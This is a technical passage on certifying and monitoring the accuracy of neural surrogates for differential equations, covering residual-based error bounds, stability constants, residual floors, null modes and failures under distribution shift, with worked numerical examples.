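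### Constants for differential equations

For some differential equations, theory supplies the constant. One is the Poisson equation in one dimension, −u″ = a on a rod of length L, where u could be the steady temperature and a the heat supplied. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, use the bound

largest error ≤ (L²/8) × largest residual + largest boundary error

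The factor L²/8 is the worst case. The error satisfies the same equation as u, with the residual as its source, so a constant residual ε produces an error of εx(L − x)/2. This error peaks at εL²/8 in the middle of the rod, and no other residual of that size produces a larger error.

The earlier example u″ = 12x², with the exact solution x⁴, has this form with L = 1. For the prediction x⁴ + 0.01 sin(πx), the largest residual is 0.01π², or about 0.099, which gives an error bound of 0.0123. The largest true error is 0.01. The prediction x⁴ + 0.1x has zero residual inside the interval and a boundary error of 0.1, so its bound is 0.1, which equals its largest true error.

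The bound is much looser for the prediction with a single grid value 0.01 too high. On the finer grid, the residual at that point is about 8. The grid version of the equation has the same constant, 1/8, so the bound is about 1, a hundred times the true error.

### Errors that grow or decay with time

When the system evolves, an early error changes as the process continues. Suppose the true state follows x′ = Ax, where x′ is its rate of change, and the prediction leaves the residual r = x̂′ − Ax̂. (The sign is the reverse of the earlier one, which makes no difference to the size.) Subtracting the two equations gives

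e′ = Ae + r

At every moment the residual adds new error, while A stretches or shrinks the error already there. Let w be the growth rate, meaning the fastest relative rate at which A can lengthen an error. Then ‖e‖ grows no faster than w‖e‖ + ‖r‖, and integrating gives

‖e(t)‖ ≤ exp(wt) ‖e(0)‖ + ∫₀ᵗ exp(w(t − s)) ‖r(s)‖ ds

If the initial error is zero and the residual has a constant size δ, the right-hand side becomes δ(exp(wt) − 1)/w. For δ = 0.01 over 10 time units, the bound is about 0.01 when w = −1, 0.1 when w = 0, and about 220 when w = +1.

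With w = −1, old errors decay about as fast as new ones appear. With w = +1, the residual would have to be below 0.0000005 to bring the bound back down to 0.01. Making the residual ten times smaller extends the useful forecast by only about 2.3 time units, since exp(2.3) is about 10. Chaotic systems have positive growth rates, and Hsiang and colleagues conclude that worst-case bounds for them are too loose to be informative.

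The size of the bound depends heavily on w. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov, 2026) uses the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2, which is the smallest valid w for a linear system. An older choice is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which A can multiply a vector's length. It is never negative, so a bound based on it can't decay even when the real error does. It also counts rotation as growth. In the paper's example of a system that spirals slowly outwards, the true error at the end of the run was 0.0006. The eigenvalue was 0.35 and gave an upper bound of 0.023, while the Lipschitz constant was 20 and gave one of 57 million.

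It is unsafe to take the growth rate from the eigenvalues of A itself. *Certified machine learning* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2022) includes a factor in front of the exponential to cover temporary growth, but sets it to 1 for any diagonalisable A. That is right for ordinary lengths only if the eigenvectors are at right angles. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −2) has eigenvalues −1 and −2, which suggest steady decay, but an error of (0, 1) grows to a length of about 2.5 by time 0.7 before it shrinks. The safe growth rate for this matrix is about +3.5.

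### Certified bounds for physics-informed networks

Much of this work concerns physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs, which researchers train to make the equation's residual small. A typical PINN takes a position and a time and returns the predicted solution there. Its output is a smooth function of those inputs, so software can differentiate it without stencils. The bounds don't depend on how the prediction was made, so they also apply to other surrogates with differentiable outputs.

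Hillebrecht and Unger's bound for ordinary differential equations, which involve time but not space, has the form given above. For nonlinear equations it needs a Lipschitz constant. In their first test, x′ = −2x, they used the decay rate of −2 and got a bound only a little above the true error. In the second, a pendulum on a moving cart, they restarted the calculation from known states every 0.08 seconds, and the bound held throughout. The restarts were essential because the Lipschitz constant, calculated from the pendulum's printed parameters, is at least 14.8 per second. The exponential factor is therefore about 3 over one interval but more than 10²⁵ over the full 4 seconds.

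Hillebrecht and Unger estimated the Lipschitz constant from sampled points, and they warn that too few points can make the estimate too low, which invalidates the bound. The time integral is slow to compute, since even the simple test needed the residual at about 250 time points. They therefore trained a second network to approximate the bound, penalizing underestimates 1,000 times as heavily as overestimates. This network is faster, but its output is not guaranteed to bound the error.

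A companion paper with the same main title, *Certified machine learning* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2022), extends the method to linear partial differential equations. The bound now has two constants, the growth rate w and a factor M ≥ 1 for temporary growth, and the user must know both. If the network meets the boundary condition only approximately, the user also needs a limit on how far boundary errors can affect the interior. The tightness varied widely between the four tests:

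- **Heat:** Using the known decay rate made the bound 2.25 times smaller at the final time than assuming only that errors don't grow.
- **Transport of a fixed pattern:** The bound stayed within the same order of magnitude as the error, even at times up to twice as long as those in training.
- **Klein–Gordon waves:** The bound began about 100 times too high. When Hillebrecht and Unger measured the error as an energy instead, M fell to 1 and the bound was less than 10% too high.
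- **Navier–Stokes:** The result was about 100 times the true error and wasn't a guarantee. The method treats the nonlinear and pressure terms as part of the residual, and the network conserved mass only approximately.

A better measure of size removed nearly all the looseness in the Klein–Gordon result, much as rescaling the second equation did in the small example. The looser version also has a gap in its guarantee, because Hillebrecht and Unger estimated M from random trials, which can show only that M is at least 164.

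*Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Liu, Huang and Protopapas, 2023) gives error bounds for linear ordinary differential equations, some nonlinear ones whose nonlinear term has a small coefficient, and first-order linear partial differential equations. The paper assumes that the network satisfies the initial and boundary conditions exactly, which its architecture can ensure. For linear equations with constant coefficients, it gives one bound that is quick to compute and another that is slower to compute but tighter.

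Suppose the error obeys e″ + 3e′ + 2e = r and the residual never exceeds 0.01. The equation has two decay rates, 1 and 2. The quick method divides the largest residual by the product of the rates, which gives an error bound of 0.005 at all times. The slower method integrates the residual once for each rate. At time 0.1 it gives a bound of 0.000045, because the error has had little time to build up. The slower method's bound is never larger than the quick method's.

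### Bounds from below

An upper bound above the tolerance doesn't show that a prediction is bad, since the bound may just be loose. A lower bound above the tolerance does. Huseynov and colleagues derive one by replacing w with ℓ, the slowest rate at which an error can grow, and subtracting the residual's contribution instead of adding it:

‖e(t)‖ ≥ exp(ℓt) ‖e(0)‖ − ∫₀ᵗ exp(ℓ(t − s)) ‖r(s)‖ ds

In a nonlinear test with outward growth and rotation, the final error was 0.0386, between a lower bound of 0.0330 and an upper bound of 0.0601. The Lipschitz version of the upper bound was 22.7. For nonlinear systems, these bounds hold only while the true and predicted paths stay in a region where the user has established the growth rates.

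The lower bound is useful when the initial error is large compared with what the residual adds. If the network matches the starting state exactly, e(0) is zero and so is the bound. For linear systems, Huseynov and colleagues avoid this by using the residual's direction as well as its size to calculate individual components of the error. In a system of 96 variables, their lower bound was two-thirds of the true final error, while the upper bound was about 5,500 times too high.

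### Between the sample points

These bounds need a limit on the residual at every point or time, but a monitor evaluates it at only finitely many. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a check can fail badly, using the simple equation u(x) = 0 for x between 0 and 1, where the residual is the prediction itself.

Suppose the correct value is 0 everywhere, and a prediction is zero at the points 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. Between each pair of neighboring points, it rises to 1 within a distance of 2⁻ⁿ, stays there, and drops back to zero just before the next point. With n = 10, the residual is zero at all 11 sample points, but the prediction is wrong by 1 over more than 98% of the interval. Adding more points doesn't help if the prediction changes with them, because the sampled residual stays at zero while the average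 error approaches 1 as n grows.

Anwer and colleagues prove a general version. For any finite set of sample points and any point outside it, adding a narrow bump to the prediction can change its value at that point by any amount without changing any sampled value or derivative. A particular network may be unable to produce that bump, but checking the samples alone can't rule the bump out.

The problem also occurs in trained networks. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024) checked a published PINN for the spread of contaminants in groundwater. The largest residual was 0.0011 among 10,000 random points, but 21.09 among a million.

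Mukherjee and colleagues address this by requiring the predictions to lie in a compact set of functions. A set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The oscillating predictions don't meet this condition because they become steeper without limit. If the predictions lie in a compact set and their true residuals shrink to zero, any limit they approach has zero residual, so it must be the solution, provided there is only one.

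In practice, a limit on the steepness of the functions and on their value at one point is enough when the error is measured by its largest value. If the equation contains derivatives, those need limits on their steepness too. For a single prediction, Mukherjee and colleagues give a bound of the form

largest error ≤ C × (largest sampled residual + ω(d))

Here d is the largest distance from any point to its nearest sample, and ω(d) is the most that a function in the set can change over that distance. In the example u(x) = 0, suppose the slope can't exceed 5 and the samples are 0.01 apart. Then d is 0.005, and a prediction that is zero at every sample can't exceed 0.025 anywhere. The oscillating prediction with n = 10 has a slope of 1,024, so the limit on slope excludes it.

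### Bounding the residual over the whole domain

A more direct approach is to bound the residual everywhere, which removes the term for the gaps. The method divides the domain into small boxes. For each box, it calculates the range of values that every part of the network can take over inputs in that box, working forward layer by layer. It does the same for the derivatives, then combines the results into a range for the residual.

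Interval arithmetic quickly produces bounds that are too wide because it ignores how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1 instead of at 0. Eiras and colleagues reduce this widening by enclosing each quantity between two linear functions of the input, which preserves part of the dependence. Their method certifies the residual, and Mukherjee and colleagues multiply such a certified residual by a stability constant to bound the error.

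Neural operators add a complication because their input is a function. In an example from Hsiang and colleagues, the input gains a ripple that is zero at all eight points of a grid and positive between them. A check on the grid can't detect the ripple, but a simple operator that acts on the whole function, keeping its average and its slowest wave, returns an output that is 0.1 higher everywhere. Hsiang and colleagues therefore carry upper and lower bound functions through the network and bound the error of every numerical integral it computes.

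The table compares the resulting error bounds with errors measured against an exact or numerical solution. The measure of error size differs between rows, so only the ratios can be compared across rows.

| Equation | Source | Error bound | Measured error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic solid, 2D | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.0155 | 0.0106 | 1.5 |
| Waves, 1D | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.00047 | 0.00025 | 1.9 |
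| Poisson, 2D | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.0040 | 0.0018 | 2.2 |
| Van der Pol oscillator, stiffest case | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.232 | 0.0012 | 190 |
| Poisson, 1D | Hsiang and colleagues | 0.016 | 0.0031 | 5.2 |
| Poisson, 2D | Hsiang and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.0049 | 76 |
| Burgers | Hsiang and colleagues | 1.02 | 0.0024 | 430 |
| Helmholtz, 1D | Hsiang and colleagues | 18.0 | 0.0007 | 26,000 |

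The residual bounds in Hsiang and colleagues' tests were tight, so nearly all of the looseness in the error bounds comes from the stability constants. The Helmholtz equation, −u″ − κ²u = a, is an extreme case. An error shaped like sin(ωx) leaves a residual of (ω² − κ²) sin(ωx), which is nearly zero when ω is close to κ. The stability constant must allow for an error made up entirely of that wave, just as the bound for P allows for an error in x₂.

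In both rows for the two-dimensional Poisson equation, the error bound is about one-eighth of the certified residual, yet one bound is 2.2 times the error and the other is 76 times. The shape of the residual probably explains the difference. The constant is accurate when the residual is smooth and has one sign. When the residual oscillates rapidly, a small error produces a large residual, as with the single wrong grid value in the earlier example, so the bound is loose. A good constant for the equation therefore does not guarantee a tight bound for a particular surrogate.

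These calculations are slow. Certifying the residual for the two-dimensional Poisson equation took Mukherjee and colleagues 45 minutes. That may be acceptable for a PINN that represents one solution, because one certificate covers the whole domain. A neural operator needs a new certificate for each input. Hsiang and colleagues' runs took between 29 seconds and 9 minutes on a large graphics processor, while a conventional solver solves a one-dimensional Poisson problem in a fraction of a second. For now, the method is better suited to auditing a surrogate before use than to checking each prediction.

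The certificate also applies to an idealised network that uses exact integrals where the deployed code sums over grid points. It can cover only what the user has an equation for. Hsiang and colleagues applied the method to a weather network with 572.5 million parameters, and certified that its predicted temperature for one afternoon didn't exceed 47.24 °C anywhere in California. This limits the predicted temperature but not how far it could be from the actual temperature.

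### When only one output matters

Often the user needs a single number, such as a wing's drag or the temperature at one point. If that number is a weighted sum of the unknowns, J = ℓ · x, its error follows from the identity e = −A⁻¹r:

error in J = −g · r, where Aᵀg = ℓ

The vector g is the adjoint solution, which holds the weights mentioned earlier, one for each equation.

In the small example, let J be x₂, so that ℓ = (0, 1) and g = (0, 1,000). For P, the residual is (−0.1, 0), and the formula gives an error of exactly 0 in x₂. For Q, the residual is (0, −0.001), and the formula gives an error of 1. Both are correct, whereas the bound based on size allowed for an error of 100 in P. The formula improves on that bound because it uses the sign and position of each entry in the residual. Multiplying the length of g by the length of r discards this information and gives 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 for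 P again.

Anwer and colleagues use this method to put an interval around the solution's value at a chosen point. The identity holds only if the network outputs a set of values on a finite-element mesh and the residual comes from the same discrete equations as A. It gives only the error relative to the mesh solution, so the interval needs an allowance for the difference between the mesh solution and the exact solution. Anwer and colleagues derive a fully computable allowance for a class of one-dimensional problems. For other problems, the user has to supply one from theory. In three dimensions, the weights for a single point can grow as the mesh becomes finer, and they found that averages over a small fixed region behave better.

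Solving for g takes about as much work as solving the original linear problem. Reusing g for many right-hand sides b seems to avoid this, but if A is fixed then g · b is already the exact value of J, and the surrogate isn't needed for it. Adjoint weights are therefore more useful when they are approximate. Suppose g̃ is a rough solution of Aᵀg = ℓ. Then

error in J = −g̃ · r + (ℓ − Aᵀg̃) · e

The last term is the product of the error in the weights and the error in the prediction, so it is small if both are small. With g̃ = (0, 990) in place of (0, 1,000), the estimate for Q is 0.99 instead of 1. Bounding the last term, for example by replacing the size of e with its upper bound ‖r‖/σ_min, restores the guarantee.

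For nonlinear equations such as those for airflow, engineers linearise the problem around the prediction before solving for the weights. The result is an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound unless they can also bound the linearisation error. The estimate is often enough to show whether a large residual in the wake has much effect on the drag.

### Is a bound worth computing?

Someone building a monitor can settle this with a few dozen held-out cases for which a reference solution exists.

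1. Compare the residual floor with the residual of the predictions. If the two are similar in size, no multiple of the residual bounds the error.
2. Look for a stability constant. It can come from a theorem about the equation or from the smallest singular value of a fixed matrix. A constant estimated from samples may be good enough for an estimate but not for a guarantee.
3. If the system evolves, multiply the growth rate by the length of the forecast. The factor exp(wt) is 7 when wt = 2, 148 when wt = 5 and 22,000 when wt = 10.
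4. Count how many acceptable predictions the bound would accept. With a tolerance of 0.05, Hsiang and colleagues' one-dimensional Poisson prediction passes. Their two-dimensional one fails, although its true error is only 0.005.
5. Time the whole calculation, including any adjoint solve, and compare it with the fallback solver.

A bound is most likely to pass all five checks for heat conduction, elastic structures, and stable systems over short periods, provided the surrogate's output is smooth. It will usually fail at least one for turbulent or chaotic flow, near a resonance, and wherever the monitored equation is only approximate. In those cases, it is more realistic to use the residual to rank predictions, with an alarm threshold set statistically from held-out errors. If the constant is the same for every case, ranking doesn't require it, but if it varies, as when the geometry changes,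 even a rough estimate may improve the ranking.

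## What a low residual does not rule out

Suppose a surrogate predicts waves that travel round a loop at speed 1, which obey ∂u/∂t + ∂u/∂x = 0. The true wave is sin(x − t), and the surrogate predicts sin(x − t + 0.5). For this prediction, ∂u/∂t is −cos(x − t + 0.5) and ∂u/∂x is cos(x − t + 0.5), so the residual is zero at every point and time. But the predicted wave is in the wrong place, and the error, 2 sin(0.25) cos(x − t + 0.25), has an amplitude 49% as large as the true wave's.

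The shifted wave also satisfies the periodic boundary condition, so only the initial condition reveals the error. At t = 0 the wave should be sin(x), but the prediction gives sin(x + 0.5).

If a surrogate outputs only the states after the initial one, the monitor can add the known initial state before the predictions and compute the residual across the first step. With states 0.1 apart in time, this residual peaks at about 5, whereas it would be close to zero for the true wave. A monitor that computes time differences only between predicted states misses the shift.

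### The right equation but the wrong problem

Without the initial condition, any shape moving at speed 1 satisfies the wave equation above, and so does a solution that is zero everywhere. *Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning* (2026) uses a residual to choose new training cases. It computes the residual from the differential equation and states the initial and boundary conditions separately. A residual computed from the differential equation alone is zero for the shifted wave.

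The same failure occurs in trained networks. *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026) describes a network for steady heat conduction that learned mainly by minimising the residual. Its residual fell almost to zero, but the temperatures it predicted were far from the exact solution. A constant temperature satisfies the heat equation in that problem, whatever the temperatures at the edges.

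A surrogate can also solve the equation for the wrong input. If a wing stays fixed on the grid while the wind changes direction, the wind angle enters only through the boundary conditions. So a surrogate that returns the flow for 5° when the user asked for 7° produces no extra residual in the interior.

Wind speed is nearly as hard to check from the interior. Suppose the model predicts double the correct velocities and eddy viscosity, and four times the correct pressures. The mass equation still holds. In the momentum equations, every term quadruples except the one for the air's own viscosity, which only doubles. That term is tiny except very close to the wing, so predicting the flow for twice the correct wind speed barely raises the residual. Comparing the prediction with the known wind at the edge of the grid catches both mistakes.

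Even when the model is solving the right problem, a small residual may be weak evidence that some of the quantities a user needs are accurate. Qiu and colleagues found that small residuals on a grid can accompany substantial errors in gradients and fluxes, even where the main field is accurate. This matters to an engineer who needs to know the heat flow through a wall rather than the wall's temperature.

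### Equations with more than one solution

Sometimes the initial and boundary conditions don't determine a single solution either. A thin strip compressed from both ends can bow to the left or to the right. In a simple model, the sideways bend x changes at the rate x − x³, so the strip is at rest when x is −1, 0 or 1.

Suppose the real strip has bowed to −1. A prediction of −0.9 has an error of 0.1 and a residual of size 0.171. A prediction of 0.99 is bowed the wrong way and has an error of 1.99, but its residual has a size of only 0.020.

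Training can make this worse. If half the training strips bow each way and the inputs don't determine which, a network that minimises the squared error will predict the average, x = 0. This is the straight strip, which also satisfies the equation exactly. A stability check can reject it because a small disturbance near x = 0 grows, so a real strip would buckle. But the check accepts both bowed shapes, because small disturbances near x = −1 and x = 1 die away.

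For nonlinear equations, Qiu and colleagues prove that the residual matches the error, up to constant factors, near the solution of interest. The size of this region depends on the equation. For diffusion with a cubic reaction term, the result covers any bounded set of predictions. For a rubber-like solid under large deformations, it covers only predictions close to the chosen solution, and it relies on a stability condition that they assessed numerically.

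### Why the signal fades near the truth

In all these examples the true solution leaves no residual. Many monitors use an approximate equation, and then it does. Jabbary and Ghanavati analyse this case by splitting the residual in two. Let R(û) be the monitored residual of the prediction û, let u* be the reference solution, and let e = û − u* be the error. For small errors,

R(û) ≈ r* + Le, where r* = R(u*)

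The first term, r*, is the residual floor. In the second term, L is the linearised operator, which gives the change in the residual for a small change in the prediction. It is like the slope of a function of one variable. For a linear equation, L is the matrix A from the earlier examples, up to sign.

Le and the floor can reinforce or cancel each other, so the size of the residual lies between the difference and the sum of their sizes. When Le is ten times as large as the floor, the residual is between nine and eleven times the floor and mostly reflects the error. When Le is half as large as the floor, the residual can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 times the floor, and a lower residual may only mean that the error has cancelled more of the floor.

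With a single unknown, L = 1 and a floor of 0.2, the residual is 0.2 + e:

| Error | Size of residual |
|---|---|
| −2 | 1.8 |
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2.2 |

The residual clearly separates errors of size 2 from errors of size 0.2 or less. But among answers with errors of 0.2 or less, the correct one has a higher residual than two of the wrong ones. The same problem occurred in the earlier calculation for x⁴ on a coarse grid, where a smooth error cancelled part of the truncation error.

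Jabbary and Ghanavati's residual-floor theorem extends this to whole flow fields. If the floor r* is nonzero, the reference solution does not have the lowest possible residual. In the linearised problem, the nearest prediction with the lowest residual differs from the reference by −L⁺r*, where L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L, a substitute for the inverse when L has none. The size of this difference is at most that of the floor divided by the smallest nonzero singular value of L. For some errors, such as those between −0.2 and 0 in the table, reducing the residual increases the error, so minimising the residual can be a poor way to repair a prediction.

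### Measurements on 200 wing sections

The floor is substantial in practice. Jabbary and Ghanavati computed it for 200 wing-section test cases and got a mean of 0.192 and a median of 0.133 in their scaled units. The mean is well above the median, which suggests that some cases have much higher floors than most.

They also computed the residual for a uniform flow, in which the air has the same velocity and pressure everywhere, as if the wing weren't there. All the derivatives are zero, so the residual was zero in all 200 cases. Anyone choosing the flow with the lowest residual would therefore pick one with no lift or drag over the reference solution every time.

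A trained network gave a less extreme version of the same result. In 160 of the 200 cases, its predictions had a lower residual than the reference solution. The predictions were too smooth, and smoothing tends to shrink the derivatives that make up the residual. The count doesn't measure how large the errors were, but it does mean that a lower residual was no sign of a better prediction. A monitor can't detect this at run time because it would need the new case's reference solution to compute what the residual should be.

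One way to remove the floor is to compute the residual with exactly the same discrete equations as the solver. The reference solution then has a residual of zero, but the residual no longer detects the solver's numerical errors. For the wave on a loop, a simple solver might estimate each slope from the point and its upstream neighbour. With 32 grid points per wavelength and a time step half the time the wave takes to cross a cell, this solver reduces the wave's height by about 27% on each trip round the loop. A monitor using the same scheme gives the shrunken wave a residual of zero. The measured error is also zero if the reference solution comes from that solver.

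Networks do learn the numerical errors in their training data. Patel (2026), in *The Symbol of the Surrogate*, trained identical networks on data from two schemes with different numerical errors. The difference between the trained networks was more than 99.8% of the difference expected if each had copied its scheme perfectly. Computing the residual with a more accurate scheme than the solver's can reveal copied errors, but then even the solver's own solutions have a nonzero residual.

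### Errors that leave no trace

The decomposition also explains null modes. If an error satisfies Le = 0, it adds nothing to the residual, however small the floor is.

Jabbary and Ghanavati's monitor computes fewer numbers than the network predicts, so some patterns of small error, called null modes, must leave the linearised residual unchanged. On their grid of 128 by 128 cells, the network predicts two velocity components, a pressure and an eddy viscosity in each cell, or 65,536 numbers. The monitor computes three residuals per cell, or 49,152 numbers, so there are at least 16,384 independent null modes.

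The simplest null mode is a constant pressure offset. The equations contain only differences in pressure, so adding the same amount everywhere changes no residual. The offset doesn't affect lift or drag, because a uniform pressure pushes equally on all sides of a closed shape. It would change the calculated load on a panel with a known pressure behind it. Comparing the predicted pressure far upstream with its known value fixes the offset. Jabbary and Ghanavati suggest that the condition of still air at the wall would also fix it, but that condition involves only velocity.

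Eddy viscosity also has null modes. The momentum equations multiply it by the second derivatives of velocity, so wherever those derivatives are zero, the network could predict any eddy viscosity without changing the residual.

Other null modes come from the code rather than the physics. The central stencil computes the slope at a point from its two neighbours and ignores the value at the point itself. If the predicted pressure is alternately 1 too high and 1 too low from cell to cell, like the squares of a chessboard, the two neighbours always have the same error and the computed slope doesn't change. Only the one-sided formulas at the edge of the grid are affected. A second stencil that compares adjacent cells would detect the pattern everywhere.

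A low residual also does not rule out errors in an output that appears in no monitored equation, because those errors cannot affect the residual. The third output of Mou and colleagues' wave network is an example. When they tested the network on steeper waves than those in its training data, the relative error of this output rose from 0.00064 to 0.0020.

Many more errors have only a small effect on the residual. In ill-conditioned systems, L shrinks some errors far more than others. *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory and in experiments that methods that drive the residual down can still give inaccurate predictions for such systems.

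Recovering a past state from later measurements is an especially clear example. In one test by Katende, a method has to reconstruct the initial temperature along a rod from readings taken after the heat has spread. One of the deliberately flawed reconstructions contains a false ripple, 0.15 sin(30πx). By the latest observation time, diffusion has reduced this ripple to less than 0.001. The noise in the readings is about 1.5% of their typical size, so for temperatures around 1 it would be much larger than what remains of the ripple.

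Katende's error bound for such problems adds the noise level to the residuals, so the bound stays above zero even when every residual is zero. It also raises this sum to a power p between 0 and 1. If p is 0.5, reducing the sum by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by only a factor of 10.

### The band next to the wall

The monitor often checks least in the cells next to a wing, which matter most because friction on the wing depends on the flow there. Stencils that reach into the solid produce large false residuals in these cells, so Jabbary and Ghanavati set the residual to zero in them. This stops the false alarms, but errors in these cells no longer affect the score, even though errors tend to be largest there.

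Adding the wall condition to the monitor does not necessarily rule out the uniform flow, even with a heavy weight. Jabbary and Ghanavati combined the interior residual with a penalty for air moving near the wall and tested this on ten cases. The uniform flow had a penalty of 0.0053, compared with 0.0073 for the reference solution. Its interior residual is also zero, so its combined score is lower than the reference solution's at any weight.

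This happens because the grid is too coarse. Air slows to rest at the wing's surface in a layer thinner than one cell, so even in the reference solution the cells beside the wing contain fast-moving air. Some of it moves faster than the wind because it speeds up as it passes over the wing. A grid with several cells inside the layer should give a very different result, because the reference solution would have slow air at the surface and the uniform flow would not.

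When Jabbary and Ghanavati used a second network to correct the predictions, the error fell but the interior residual and the wall penalty both rose. No choice of weight would therefore have made the combined score fall with the error.

### Five kinds of shift

These blind spots determine what a residual alarm does when conditions change after deployment.

| Shift | Example | Prediction | Residual | Outcome |
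|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input on which the model fails | A network trained on wings is given a cylinder | Wrong | Usually high, but low if the wrong flow is very smooth or the error is a null mode | Usually a correct alarm |
| Unfamiliar input that the model handles well | A new family of shapes with no increase in error | Right | Low | Correctly no alarm |
| Changed law or parameter that the monitor doesn't know of | A rod now conducts heat twice as well as the stored value says | Wrong | Low | Missed error |
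| Faulty sensor feeding the input | A gauge reads 45 metres per second in a wind of 50 | Wrong | Low | Missed error |
| Shift that raises the floor | The same flow on a coarser mesh | Right | High | False alarm |

In the cylinder example, Jabbary and Ghanavati tested a network trained only on wing sections. The predicted flow was visibly wrong because the air didn't stop at the cylinder's surface. Even far from the surface, the scaled residual was about seven times as high as for wing sections that the network predicted well. The map of the residual was less useful because it showed a bright ring around the cylinder, and accurate predictions for wings had a similar ring.

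For the rod, suppose heat is supplied at a fixed rate and both ends stay at zero degrees. Doubling the conductivity halves the true temperatures. A surrogate that still uses the old conductivity predicts twice the true temperatures, and a monitor that uses the same value computes a residual of zero. If engineers retrain the surrogate on the new material but forget to update the monitor, the predictions become correct. The residual, however, rises to half the heat source, which would probably set off the alarm.

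An equation can also be true for some inputs and false for others. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers the mass equation ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0 for two sets of flows. The equation assumes constant density, and it holds for the first set, slow flow past a cylinder. It fails for the second, in which air flows over a wing at close to the speed of sound and the density varies by a median factor of 2.25 across the field. A monitor that used the equation there would flag correct predictions.

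In the sensor example, the surrogate may predict the flow at 45 metres per second perfectly. Lift grows roughly with the square of wind speed, so the predicted lift is still about 19% too low. The monitor takes its boundary condition from the same gauge, so it does not detect the error.

The risk in the last row of the table is common when a surrogate is moved to a new mesh. Li and colleagues found that the false mass imbalance in a correct flow was almost proportional to cell size on nine symmetric meshes. Doubling the cell size would therefore roughly double the residual floor, and a threshold set on the finer mesh could reject accurate predictions on the coarser one. Recomputing the residual of a few reference solutions after any such change would show whether the floor had moved.

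### Checks to add, and what they cannot reach

The monitor can close some of these gaps by making better use of the data it already has, but closing the others requires information from outside the surrogate.

| Blind spot | Additional check | Can the prediction and its existing inputs reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong phase, wind speed or wind angle | Compare with the known initial state and incoming wind | Yes |
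| Constant pressure offset | Compare with the known pressure far upstream | Yes |
| Output missing from the monitored equations | Add an equation that contains it | Yes, if there is one |
| Overly smooth or uniform flow | Compare with a uniform flow, and test the response to changed inputs | Often |
| Errors next to the wall | Use a finer mesh there, or compute the force in two ways | Partly |
| Numerical errors copied from the solver | Use a more accurate scheme for the residual | Partly |
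| Wrong choice among several stable solutions | Use the system's history or a measurement | No |
| Past state that the readings barely constrain | Take earlier or more precise readings | No |
| Changed law or parameter | Measure an output or the parameter itself | No |
| Faulty input sensor | Add a second sensor, or measure an output | No |

An extra equation may take a lot of computation to evaluate. Mou and colleagues' third output satisfies an integral equation that links every point of the water surface to every other, so checking it takes more work than computing a few derivatives.

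To check for errors near the wall, the monitor can compute lift from the pressure on the wing and again from the change in the air's momentum across the outer part of the grid. A large disagreement suggests that the flow near the wing doesn't match the flow further out. When Jabbary and Ghanavati applied both methods to reference solutions, the median errors were 4.6% for an improved surface method and less than 1% for the momentum method, so a disagreement of a few per cent is uninformative. The comparison is of little use for drag, because the momentum method's median error on predicted flows was about 2.7 times the drag itself.

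Another approach, called metamorphic testing, is to rerun the surrogate on an input changed in a way that has a known effect on the output. For example, mirroring a symmetric channel should mirror the flow. Li and colleagues planted ten faults in a surrogate for flow past a cylinder. To detect them, they mirrored the input, renumbered the mesh points, and compared the mass imbalance with that of the reference solution. These three checks caught five of the ten faults in the first trial.

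Extra checks can all miss the same faults. Multiplying the surrogate's output by a constant between 1.1 and 4 never triggered any of the three checks. The mirrored output, for example, grows by the same factor, so it still matches. Setting the sideways velocity to zero at 99% of the points triggered the renumbering check every time, but setting it to zero at every point triggered none of the checks, because the uniform fault has the symmetries they test for. When choosing an additional check, it is therefore worth testing whether it detects a planted example of the error it is meant to catch.

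These checks work better for testing a model before deployment than for flagging errors in single predictions. Li and colleagues' surrogate failed the mirror check badly on an artificial symmetric mesh, although its median one-step error on normal test data was only about 2%.

Screening the inputs helps detect unfamiliar cases. The geometry check in NVIDIA's *Guardrails* reduces each shape to 22 numbers, such as its size and position, and compares them with those of the training shapes. By default, it warns about shapes more unusual than 99% of the training set and rejects those more unusual than 99.9% of it. A second check, inside the network, warns when an input such as inlet speed falls outside the range seen in training. This second check would catch a gauge stuck at zero if the training data contained no still air, but would miss one that reads 45 instead of 50 when both speeds are in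 the range.

No calculation on the prediction can catch that second fault. A faulty gauge that reads 45 in a wind of 50 gives the surrogate and the monitor the same data as a working gauge in a wind of 45. The prediction and every number computed from it are therefore the same in both cases, but the prediction is right only when the gauge works. The same argument applies to an unrecorded change in conductivity and to a strip that could have bowed either way. A single reliable pressure reading from the wing's surface could reveal the faulty gauge, because pressure differences around the wing would be about 23% larger than predicted.

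## Testing whether the residual tracks error and distribution shift

How well a residual separates good predictions from bad ones depends on the surrogate, the equation and the inputs, so anyone building a monitor has to measure it. That means comparing each residual with the true error, which requires test cases with reference solutions. In tests on airflow, the rank correlation between residual and error ranged from 0.31 to 0.85, depending on the network and the kind of test case.

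### A test in five steps

1. Choose the error measure that matters to the user before looking at any residuals. The choice can reverse a comparison. For a model of flow through porous ground, Qiu and colleagues compared a standard grid network with one that they had trained on a residual. The grid network's error was 1.1% against 4.3% when they compared only the values of the solution and the flux. It was 19% against 0.8% when they also compared the solution's slopes and the flux's divergence.
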